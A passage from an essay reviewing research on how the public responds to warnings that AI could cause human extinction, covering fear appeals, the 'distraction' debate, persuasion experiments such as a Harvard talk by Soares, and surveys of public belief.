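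*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a newer review of 54 articles (42 of them from 2020 to 2024), reports that frightening messages generally led people to look for more information, talk about vaccination, and view it more favourably. They also increased intentions to get vaccinated, but only one of the 54 articles measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccination. If fear often fails to get people to a clinic, it is probably even less likely to get them to campaign for an international treaty.

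### Reminders of death

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction warnings are especially unlikely to mobilise the public. They want people to demand AI regulation, and think campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than extinction. They give three psychological reasons, the first of which comes from terror management theory. According to this theory, people control their anxiety about death by holding on to a worldview that gives life meaning and by thinking well of themselves, and a reminder of death makes them defend both. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention but that most will then dismiss it.

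The experimental evidence for the theory is weaker than this confidence suggests. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about their own death or another subject, then read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country. Many Labs 4, published by Klein and colleagues in 2022, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants. The effect did not appear, whether or not the laboratories followed advice from the original researchers.

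Defenders of the theory objected that the organisers had departed from their plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that a stricter analysis revealed an effect. Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many inclusion rules, and most of their analyses favoured no effect. One failed replication can't refute a theory that researchers have tested in hundreds of ways, but it does make the theory a poor basis for telling people what not to say.

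Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory on actual warnings, which is closer to the question about AI. Of their 248 samples, 89 received messages that explicitly mentioned death. The theory implies that such messages should work better when they recommend something that raises self-esteem, such as dieting, and worse when they ask people to give up something that raises it, such as tanning. They should also work better after a delay, because people refute the threat at first and turn to long-term goals later. None of these predictions held. The prediction about delay also conflicts with Trippenbach and colleagues' own expectation that people's interest will fade after the first shock.

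Extinction warnings could succeed even if the theory were right. If people defend their worldview more strongly after thinking about death, those who already distrust powerful technology companies should become more hostile to them after a warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act. They suggest that its members are unusual in this respect, which is possible but remains a guess. In their own message test, extinction was the least persuasive of six themes. Even if that result accurately reflects what people prefer, fear of death may not be the reason. The theory also concerns death, so it offers little guidance on threats of endless suffering, for which research on belief in hell is more relevant.

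### Fast growth and unfamiliar danger

The second barrier that Trippenbach and colleagues propose is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but a person who sees it go from one to two in the first year may expect it to reach only eleven. The bias is well established and affects even highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic, so people dismiss them.

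This is plausible for warnings that depend on a short timeline. Someone who extends AI's recent progress in a straight line will find Coxon's date, the end of the decade, absurd. The bias affects estimates of how soon AI could become dangerous, but a listener who expects superintelligence in fifty years can still believe that it would kill everyone. Speakers can also do the projection for the audience, as doctors tell patients how an infection will spread without teaching them the mathematics.

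The third barrier is the lack of personal reference points. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has experienced a machine taking over the world, and Trippenbach and colleagues think that films such as *Terminator*, though familiar, make the danger seem fictional. They contrast this with the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, which any parent can imagine. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until these stories became prominent in August 2025.

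This seems the most convincing of their three reasons, although the self-reference effect concerns memory, and people who remember a message don't necessarily act on it. Extinction warnings vary in how personal they are. Soares's "your most likely cause of death" refers to the listener, while "societal-scale risks" in the CAIS statement refers to nobody in particular. Climate researchers have tested whether making a danger feel closer has any effect.

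### Climate change

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, while a control group read a passage from a novel. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Another presented it as an immediate local threat and asked people how it affected them personally. Afterwards participants rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and decided whether to share a fact about the climate on social media. They could also have up to eight real trees planted by completing a tedious search through a page of numbers for each one.

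The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who read it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group, and it seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. The local, personal message raised belief the most, though only by 2.3 points out of 100, and it also appeared to reduce tree planting. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile, as Witte's model would predict when efficacy is low.

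The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, removed this problem with a follow-up task in which effort took no longer than rest. In the task, 3,055 of the participants, from six countries, chose between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes for ten seconds to earn more money for charity. After the doom message, they chose effort for a climate charity about 3% more often, relative to a charity that provides food. However, the message did not reliably increase motivation as measured by the researchers' mathematical model, while the local, personal message did well on both measures.

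Alarm helped a climate message to spread, and its effect on effort was small and depended on the task. The huge reach of Coxon's post may be an example of the same pattern. The finding about policy support is more worrying for those who warn about AI. The doom message backfired on people who doubted climate change, and they were a minority, since participants' average belief was about 86 out of 100. Belief that AI will cause extinction is probably much lower, so the audience for extinction warnings may include many more doubters. But doubting a forecast about AI is different from rejecting an established fact about the climate, and the two groups might not respond in the same way.

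Making people feel capable does not necessarily lead them to act, either. *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?* found in one round that speeches appealing to what people share left listeners feeling less helpless and more empowered. However, the speeches it compared did not differ significantly in how many listeners signed a petition or gave the maximum donation. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* (2026) does report an increase in advocacy, activism and civic participation. It also cites an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots climate advocacy or activism. If decades of warnings about a danger people can already observe have mobilised so few, it would be unfair to judge extinction warnings a failure because they have not yet produced a mass movement.

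### The Day After

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The broadcast is the closest thing to a mass experiment with a vivid extinction-scale warning. Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success, citing a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak of its effects on attitudes. But Adams and colleagues, who surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast, reported that opinions about nuclear policy had hardly changed. A film can make people think about a danger without changing what they want done about it, especially when they already hold firm views.

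Trippenbach and colleagues explain why a film about nuclear war might work where a warning about AI would not. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This difference is real, but it explains less about the American audience than about a European or Japanese one, because no enemy had bombed Kansas City and many viewers were too young to remember the war. The film gave them a reference point by showing familiar streets, farms and hospitals. A film about AI could do the same, but it would have to show how the machines kill people, and those who warn about AI disagree about that or refuse to speculate.

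Viewers in 1983 also had something to support. The campaign for a nuclear freeze was asking both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and people could join it the next morning. Those who want to halt the development of superintelligence have a similar demand, but fewer people know about it. A frightening message may also achieve more by reaching one person who can act on it than by reaching millions who can't. President Reagan, who saw the film before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing a class of missiles. Many other things led to that treaty, and how much the film contributed is unknown.

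### How bad people think extinction is

People who work to prevent human extinction often consider it far worse than any catastrophe that leaves survivors, because it would also destroy humanity's entire future. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a way to test whether others agree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80%, or between 80% and 100%. Choosing the second means regarding extinction as uniquely bad.

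| What participants considered | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human deaths, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Deaths of zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Human deaths, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Human deaths, with survivors' descendants enjoying a long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

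Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims of human extinction and neglect the lost future. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras, or when humans died out through sterility and nobody was killed, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Among 28 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without being prompted.

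Speakers and audiences may agree that extinction would be terrible, but for different reasons. Someone who spends a career on AI risk may be thinking of the trillions of people who would never live, whereas most listeners think of those who would die. The warning "AI may kill you and your children" appeals to what listeners already care about, but gives them little reason to treat AI as more important than a pandemic that would kill most of humanity. Describing the lost future can change that, but it makes the message longer and more abstract. The largest effect also occurred only when participants had to assume a near-utopia.

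Coleman and colleagues investigated why people who think extinction is bad and fairly likely do not put it first. The median American in their surveys gave a 5% chance of extinction this century from any cause, and the median Chinese participant gave 15%. When Americans ranked eight problems, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% for it to become society's top priority. A speaker who puts the risk from AI at 10% is therefore giving a figure twice the typical American listener's estimate for all causes, but only a third of the level that listener says would make extinction the top priority.

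In two experiments by Coleman and colleagues, changing how people judged the risk of extinction did not change their priorities. In the first, the researchers began by asking some participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but these participants gave extinction no more weight against healthcare, education and other current problems than the control group did. In the second, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the size of a loss by its probability. The training reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5% and did not affect priorities.

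Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own control groups give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale from −3 (strongly favour the current problem) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the control group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. Before answering, the first group had read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, while the second had estimated how likely extinction was. The samples were separate, so the difference may have another cause. But it is larger than the effect of either intervention, and it suggests that priorities may depend on whether people have just been thinking about the outcome or its likelihood.

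## Experiments on what AI warnings do to beliefs

Many critics of extinction warnings think that headlines about extinction distract people from bias, surveillance and job loss. Researchers have tested this claim, and they have also measured how much an article, a video or a talk changes people's estimates of the danger itself.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis is that extinction warnings draw concern away from present harms. *Nature* endorsed it in a June 2023 editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, as the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recounts in his reply, *Big bang, low bar*. They also thought that the prospect of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna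 and Emily Bender listed what they considered the real threats, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023).

Lennard revived the argument in September 2026, a few days after Coxon's post, when several chief executives had called for AI development to slow down. Whether or not they meant it, she argues, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way to not address" the harm AI already does, and it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Ball (2026) made the same charge that day in his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*.

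The hypothesis assumes that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, and people tend to worry about what others worry about. But someone who becomes afraid of one danger of a technology may start to notice others, so a warning about extinction could increase concern about bias or job loss.

Price objects that *Nature*'s editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management, which is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Institutions follow this rule when they choose which mistakes to risk. Emergency rooms treat many people with harmless chest pain as possible heart attack patients so that they miss few real ones, and criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to convict few innocent ones. He suggests the safety of commercial aviation,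 about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment is half a million times higher, although a single flight and the arrival of superhuman AI are hardly comparable. He concludes that people who want to set the concern aside bear the burden of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet it. *Nature and the machines*, his earlier reply with a colleague, calls the editorial "a serious failure of judgement".

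This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't answer the critics' factual claim, because a danger can deserve attention and still take attention away from other dangers. Price replies that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions about AI now may limit what people can do later. In their August 2023 TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan likewise argued that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. These are reasons why nobody should have to choose between the two concerns, but experiments can test whether people do so without noticing.

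### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

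The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting data. In February they asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various harms. They then realised that this question might mix up a harm's probability with its severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

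The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 0.28 points higher than in the control group in February and 0.25 points higher in June. An effect of 0.25 could mean that one reader in four moved up by a single point, or that one in sixteen jumped from 1 to 5. It is about 6% of the scale's range. If individual answers typically lie about 1.2 points from the average, which is common on such scales, the effect is about 0.2 standard deviations. A few headlines thus had an effect a little smaller than the 0.29 that the large meta-analysis found for fear appeals in general.

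The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if there were no real effects, three or four of those tests would fall below the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance, so they raised the p-values to account for the number of tests.

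| Judgement about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
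| Impact if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven changes are positive, whereas most should be negative if extinction warnings distracted people from bias and job loss. Only the rise of 0.18 in February is clearly distinguishable from chance, and critics had predicted a fall. Most of the other rises are small enough to be chance. The results give little reason to think that extinction warnings make people more worried about bias or job loss, and even less reason to think they make people less worried.

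The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the critics. It only narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance after the adjustment and would easily pass without it. However, the June experiment measured impact again and found a small rise. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the June data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, but hardly with a fall of 0.42. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The samples also differed, since half of the people in May were British. Each person in May rated only one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas everyone in June rated all of them. Readers in May may also have used the scale differently, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may give a biased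 hiring program a 6 instead of a 7 and still be just as angry about it.

The impact ratings are also odd because people rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of AI's benefits and of present harms such as biased software. They would surely have rated the catastrophe far higher if they had understood it to mean everyone's death and used the scale accordingly. The question is therefore a crude measure of how much people care about existential risks or present harms. The differences in likelihood and capability are easier to interpret. Participants thought AI much more able and likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

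In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes, one of the researchers, says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. This is a more careful claim than the title of the researchers' article. The evidence supports her wording, but it leaves open the reverse possibility, that a steady supply of stories about deepfakes and bias makes people less worried about extinction.

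### Attention in politics and the press

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had put forward the distraction argument, called the study a "nice paper" and wrote that it was a good opportunity to admit "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments did not persuade him, but such public retractions are rare in this debate. He also pointed out that the argument has two versions. The first, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, is that individuals who hear about extinction care less about present harms. The second is that people who campaign about extinction crowd out those who campaign about present harms when governments make policy.

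*Nature*'s editors and Lennard seem to have had mainly the second version in mind. A survey participant can rate two dangers as high, but a legislator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. Editors and ministers might change what they work on even if no reader's opinion changed. An experiment on readers also can't show whether chief executives talk about extinction to change the subject.

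The evidence on policy is circumstantial. Narayanan thought that warnings about extinction had not distracted policymakers from present harms either, because the two camps had often benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together. His main example was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, which came after months of publicity about extinction and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, had worried that talk of hypothetical harms would divert resources and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Her organisation received $1.33 million from the Ford Foundation in August 2023, more than twice the foundation's previous grant to it. Foundations take months to decide on grants, though, so a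 shift in their interests that spring might not have affected grants yet.

Critics can point to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. This is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do the work, but ministers still spent the day mostly on catastrophic risks. It is also hard to tell from the agenda what they would otherwise have discussed, which might have been chip exports or a subject unrelated to AI.

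### How far one reading moves people

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public more aware of existential risks, made an early attempt to measure whether people come to believe warnings about AI. In 2023 it showed news articles and videos about AI and extinction to 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50. Before and after, it asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

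The Observatory also asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction. It counted someone's awareness as increased if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of people met this standard. The standard is low, because someone who has just watched a video about AI causing extinction can meet it simply by remembering the video. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise in either measure came from the arguments and how much from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, tested more articles and videos and added a rating of concern from 0 to 10, but it too only compared each person's answers before and after.

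The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the idea was new to its audience. Before seeing the material, more than nine in ten participants did not name AI, robots or anything similar. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who did name them had grown in later surveys using the same open question, and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts that share at about a third. The same videos would be news to fewer people today, so they might have a smaller effect.

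In a more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested a broader set of beliefs. They mainly wanted to know whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it in human terms, as something that thinks and decides, and they found little sign of this. To check that one reading session could change anybody's views at all, they also prepared a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One passage warned that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". They chose such material partly because Palm and colleagues (2025) had found signs that stressing risk can shape how people see AI systems.

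A hundred Americans read the packet in the first five months of 2026, and Hou and colleagues kept the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test. Afterwards they had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. They were no more likely than before to think that AI will replace human workers, nor did their views change on how far users or developers are responsible when AI does harm. The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the closest of these beliefs to an extinction warning.

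Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if the packet changed people's answers with how probable they would be if it did not. For safety testing, the data were about 37 times as probable if the packet had an effect. Someone who had thought an effect as likely as not should now be about 97% sure of one, and a sceptic who had given it a 10% chance should now give it about 80%. The data on jobs were seven times as probable if the packet had no effect, which is moderate evidence that it had none. For loss of control, the factor was close to 1, meaning the data were about equally probable either way, and more participants might have settled the question.

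For answers about AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was 147,324. The average answer almost certainly changed, but the change may have been small, because a tiny change that nearly everyone shares can produce an enormous Bayes factor. The factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected beforehand.

The result for society is more reliable than the one for testing. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but for safety testing and loss of control they used different questions the second time, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions about testing led to gloomier answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of chatbots and recommendation systems. Comparing the two groups could have removed this doubt, but the published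 analysis compares Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

The packet may have worsened people's general opinion of AI without convincing them of the particular danger it described. That would matter more to someone like Soares, who wants the audience to understand why superintelligence would kill them, than to a campaigner who only needs people to distrust the industry. But an inconclusive result from 97 people is too weak to establish this, and the packet mixed catastrophe with more ordinary social harm. When people described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, the packet also led them to use more human terms for the chatbot than they had before.

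### A talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the results of audience surveys from before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies can develop it largely unimpeded.

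After the event, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one, and 54 did not change. Using the midpoint of each range, the average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but a median can cross into the next range when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, which left little room for an increase. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

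Kestin and Soares describe the evidence that the event raised people's estimates as a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. This comes from the 35 people who changed their answers:

1. If each of them had been equally likely to go up or down, the probability of this particular pattern of 29 rises and 6 falls would be (1/2)^35, or about one in 34 billion.
2. The hypothesis that fits best is that each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, or 83%. The probability of the same pattern is then (29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6, or about one in 9.2 million.
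3. Dividing the larger probability by the smaller one gives about 3,734.

The ratio is biased in the event's favour because the 83% comes from the data it is supposed to explain, and no other value would give a ratio as high. A Bayes factor avoids this by averaging over many possible values, weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand. If every chance of going up, from 0 to 100%, had seemed equally likely, the ratio would be about 590 to 1, which is still strong evidence that people who changed their minds mostly moved upwards. Neither ratio takes account of the 54 people who did not change their minds, or of how far the others moved.

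More importantly, the ratio can't show why people changed their answers. There was no control group, such as people who heard a talk on another subject or who answered the same questions twice, an hour apart. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even in an anonymous poll. Soares gave the talk and then co-wrote the paper about it, and the audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. It counts in the event's favour that Kestin raised objections, so the audience also heard arguments against Soares's view.

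How people responded depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | No change | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

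One more attendee, who had heard nothing about the subject before, raised their estimate. The pattern is what one would expect if the arguments themselves had some effect, since they are new to newcomers but familiar to people who have read about them for years. Social pressure could also produce it, because people who know little about a subject have less reason to resist the mood of the room. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. It is debatable whether that increase is healthy after a single hour, most of it spent listening to one advocate.

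The experts have attracted interest because they are the only group in which nobody's answer went up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, such as the possibility that language models may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. Or perhaps the experts already knew Soares's side, so only the objections could be new to them. But only two experts changed their answers, which is too few to show that informed people find the warning less convincing. If each was equally likely to go up or down, there was a one in four chance that both would go down.

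People in this audience who had read a great deal about AI risk arrived with similar estimates to people who had read little, and were not noticeably more worried. This may be because newcomers who thought the idea ridiculous presumably did not attend.

### Whether the effect lasts

All of these researchers measured beliefs in the same session as the warning. The Observatory cited earlier research and expected about half of its effect to last, but the best recent evidence on persuasion suggests that less would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which people changed their attitudes after text conversations with an AI or a skilled human persuader. The researchers contacted 2,782 of these people again five to ten months later. In the experiments for which the paper reports both initial and later effects, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage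 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

If the effects of AI warnings fade at that rate, the Observatory's average rise of 6.8 points would shrink to between 0.3 and 1 point within a year. They may fade more slowly, because people who hear that AI could kill everyone will keep encountering AI at work and in the news, whereas people persuaded by a stranger about an ordinary political issue may never think about it again. Each new story could revive the worry, or wear it out if people come to see the warning as a false alarm. Researchers would have to question the same people again months later to find out which.

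### From belief to action

In a test with real money from the same research on persuasion, the AI at first persuaded more people to give to charity than professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving once when asked evidently does not turn people into regular donors. Similarly, a person who signs a petition after an alarming talk may not write to a legislator months later.

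Experiments on AI warnings come closest to measuring action when they ask about policy. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium* describes a follow-up that asked Americans, before and after they saw media items, about a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and about their inclination to vote. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used a representative sample of 2,142 Americans to test whether positive and negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment change people's beliefs, policy preferences and intended actions. But participants can easily tell a researcher that they support a policy or intend to vote without acting on it. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, although the results in their article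 concern beliefs. A petition is a better test than a stated opinion, and it would be better still to test whether people do something that takes an evening or costs them money.

### Rival messages

Participants in these experiments mostly heard one message at a time. Outside the laboratory, a person who read Coxon's post could, less than a week later, read Lennard or Ball arguing that the whole thing was a distraction. Someone who had believed the post might then drop the belief, or might defend it more firmly because it was attacked. Kestin's objections made the Harvard event more realistic in this respect, but everyone present heard them, so the event can't show what difference objections make. An experimenter could test this by showing everyone the same warning and then giving a randomly chosen half a well-argued reply.

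The experiments also provide little evidence on the main dispute about plain speaking. The Harvard event, the Doomsday packet and the Observatory's videos show what happened after people received a warning, but not whether a milder one would have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues did compare themes, and extinction came last, but they measured reactions to slogans rather than changes in belief. A direct test would give the same speaker the same evidence and the same stated probability, and vary only whether the speaker says "this could kill everyone" or "this poses significant challenges". It could also measure trust in the speaker.

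### Death compared with suffering

These studies are even less informative about how people would respond to a warning of endless suffering. The Harvard question combined extinction and permanent disempowerment, so an attendee who expected AI to kill everyone and one who expected it to keep humanity alive in misery would have chosen the same answer. An experiment that separated the two would need messages with the same speaker, odds and number of victims, differing only in the victims' fate. Vividness would be difficult to hold constant, because a writer can describe years of pain at length, while a sudden death leaves little to describe. If readers found the message about suffering more disturbing, the experimenter would have to check that this was due to the fate itself and not the extra detail. Digital hell would need a further comparison between victims with human bodies and victims who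 exist only as software, since readers who doubt that software can feel anything might dismiss the message for that reason alone.

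## Surveys of what the public believes and which messages it prefers

Since 2023, pollsters have asked Americans about extinction by AI, and the share who seem to take it seriously has ranged from 4% to 73%, mostly because the questions were worded differently. Some of the variation reflects a real rise in alarm by the autumn of 2026, which was much clearer among liberals than among conservatives.

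### Seven questions about one danger

In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Later that month the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults several related questions and adjusted the answers to match the population. The table shows their results alongside two others from the same year.

| What people said in 2023 | Share of American adults |
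|---|---|
| They agreed with the CAIS statement | 59% |
| They were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% |
| AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction (no deadline) | 44% |
| In daily life they worried at least a fair amount about AI's negative effects | 28% |
| AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
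| AI was the most likely cause of human extinction | 4% |

All seven figures can be true at once. A campaigner who cites the 59% and a sceptic who cites the 4% are describing the same public. People can agree without effort that a risk should be a priority, but a daily worry about it has to compete with their other worries.

YouGov's question about concern is hard to interpret because, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, people might be saying how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably answer "very concerned", since the question is about everyone dying. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately, and found that 72% worried about AI only a little or not at all. Those who did worry tended to expect AI to do more harm than good, and worry was more closely linked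 to this expectation than to belief in extinction.

"Somewhat likely" is also a weak standard. In the 2023 YouGov survey, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 36% of a global inability to have children, and 25% of an alien invasion. If a quarter of the public gives that answer about aliens, the 44% for AI can't all be people who expect AI to cause extinction.

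Numerical estimates have similar problems. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the median American gave a 15% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median American surveyed by Coleman and colleagues gave a 5% chance of extinction this century from *all* causes. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so unless Americans became much more optimistic between the two surveys, at least one of these medians depends heavily on the sample or the wording.

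People also pick AI as a threat more often when a pollster mentions it first. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would name AI. A year earlier, about 17% had chosen AI from a list offered by YouGov. The opposite happened with climate change, which 58% named without help but only 38% chose from the list, probably because people ticked fewer than three boxes.

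People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, or they may think of it but fear looking silly until the list shows them it is an acceptable answer. The 2023 survey offers a little support for the second explanation. Rethink Priorities asked Americans how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said they thought so themselves. People may have been attributing to others a belief they did not want to admit, which is the kind of silence Soares hopes to break, but they may also just be bad at guessing what others think.

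### Why some people rejected the CAIS statement

In the survey that found 59% agreement with the CAIS statement, 26% disagreed. To find out why, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample the same question and had them explain their answers. This time 31% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations by theme, and some people gave more than one:

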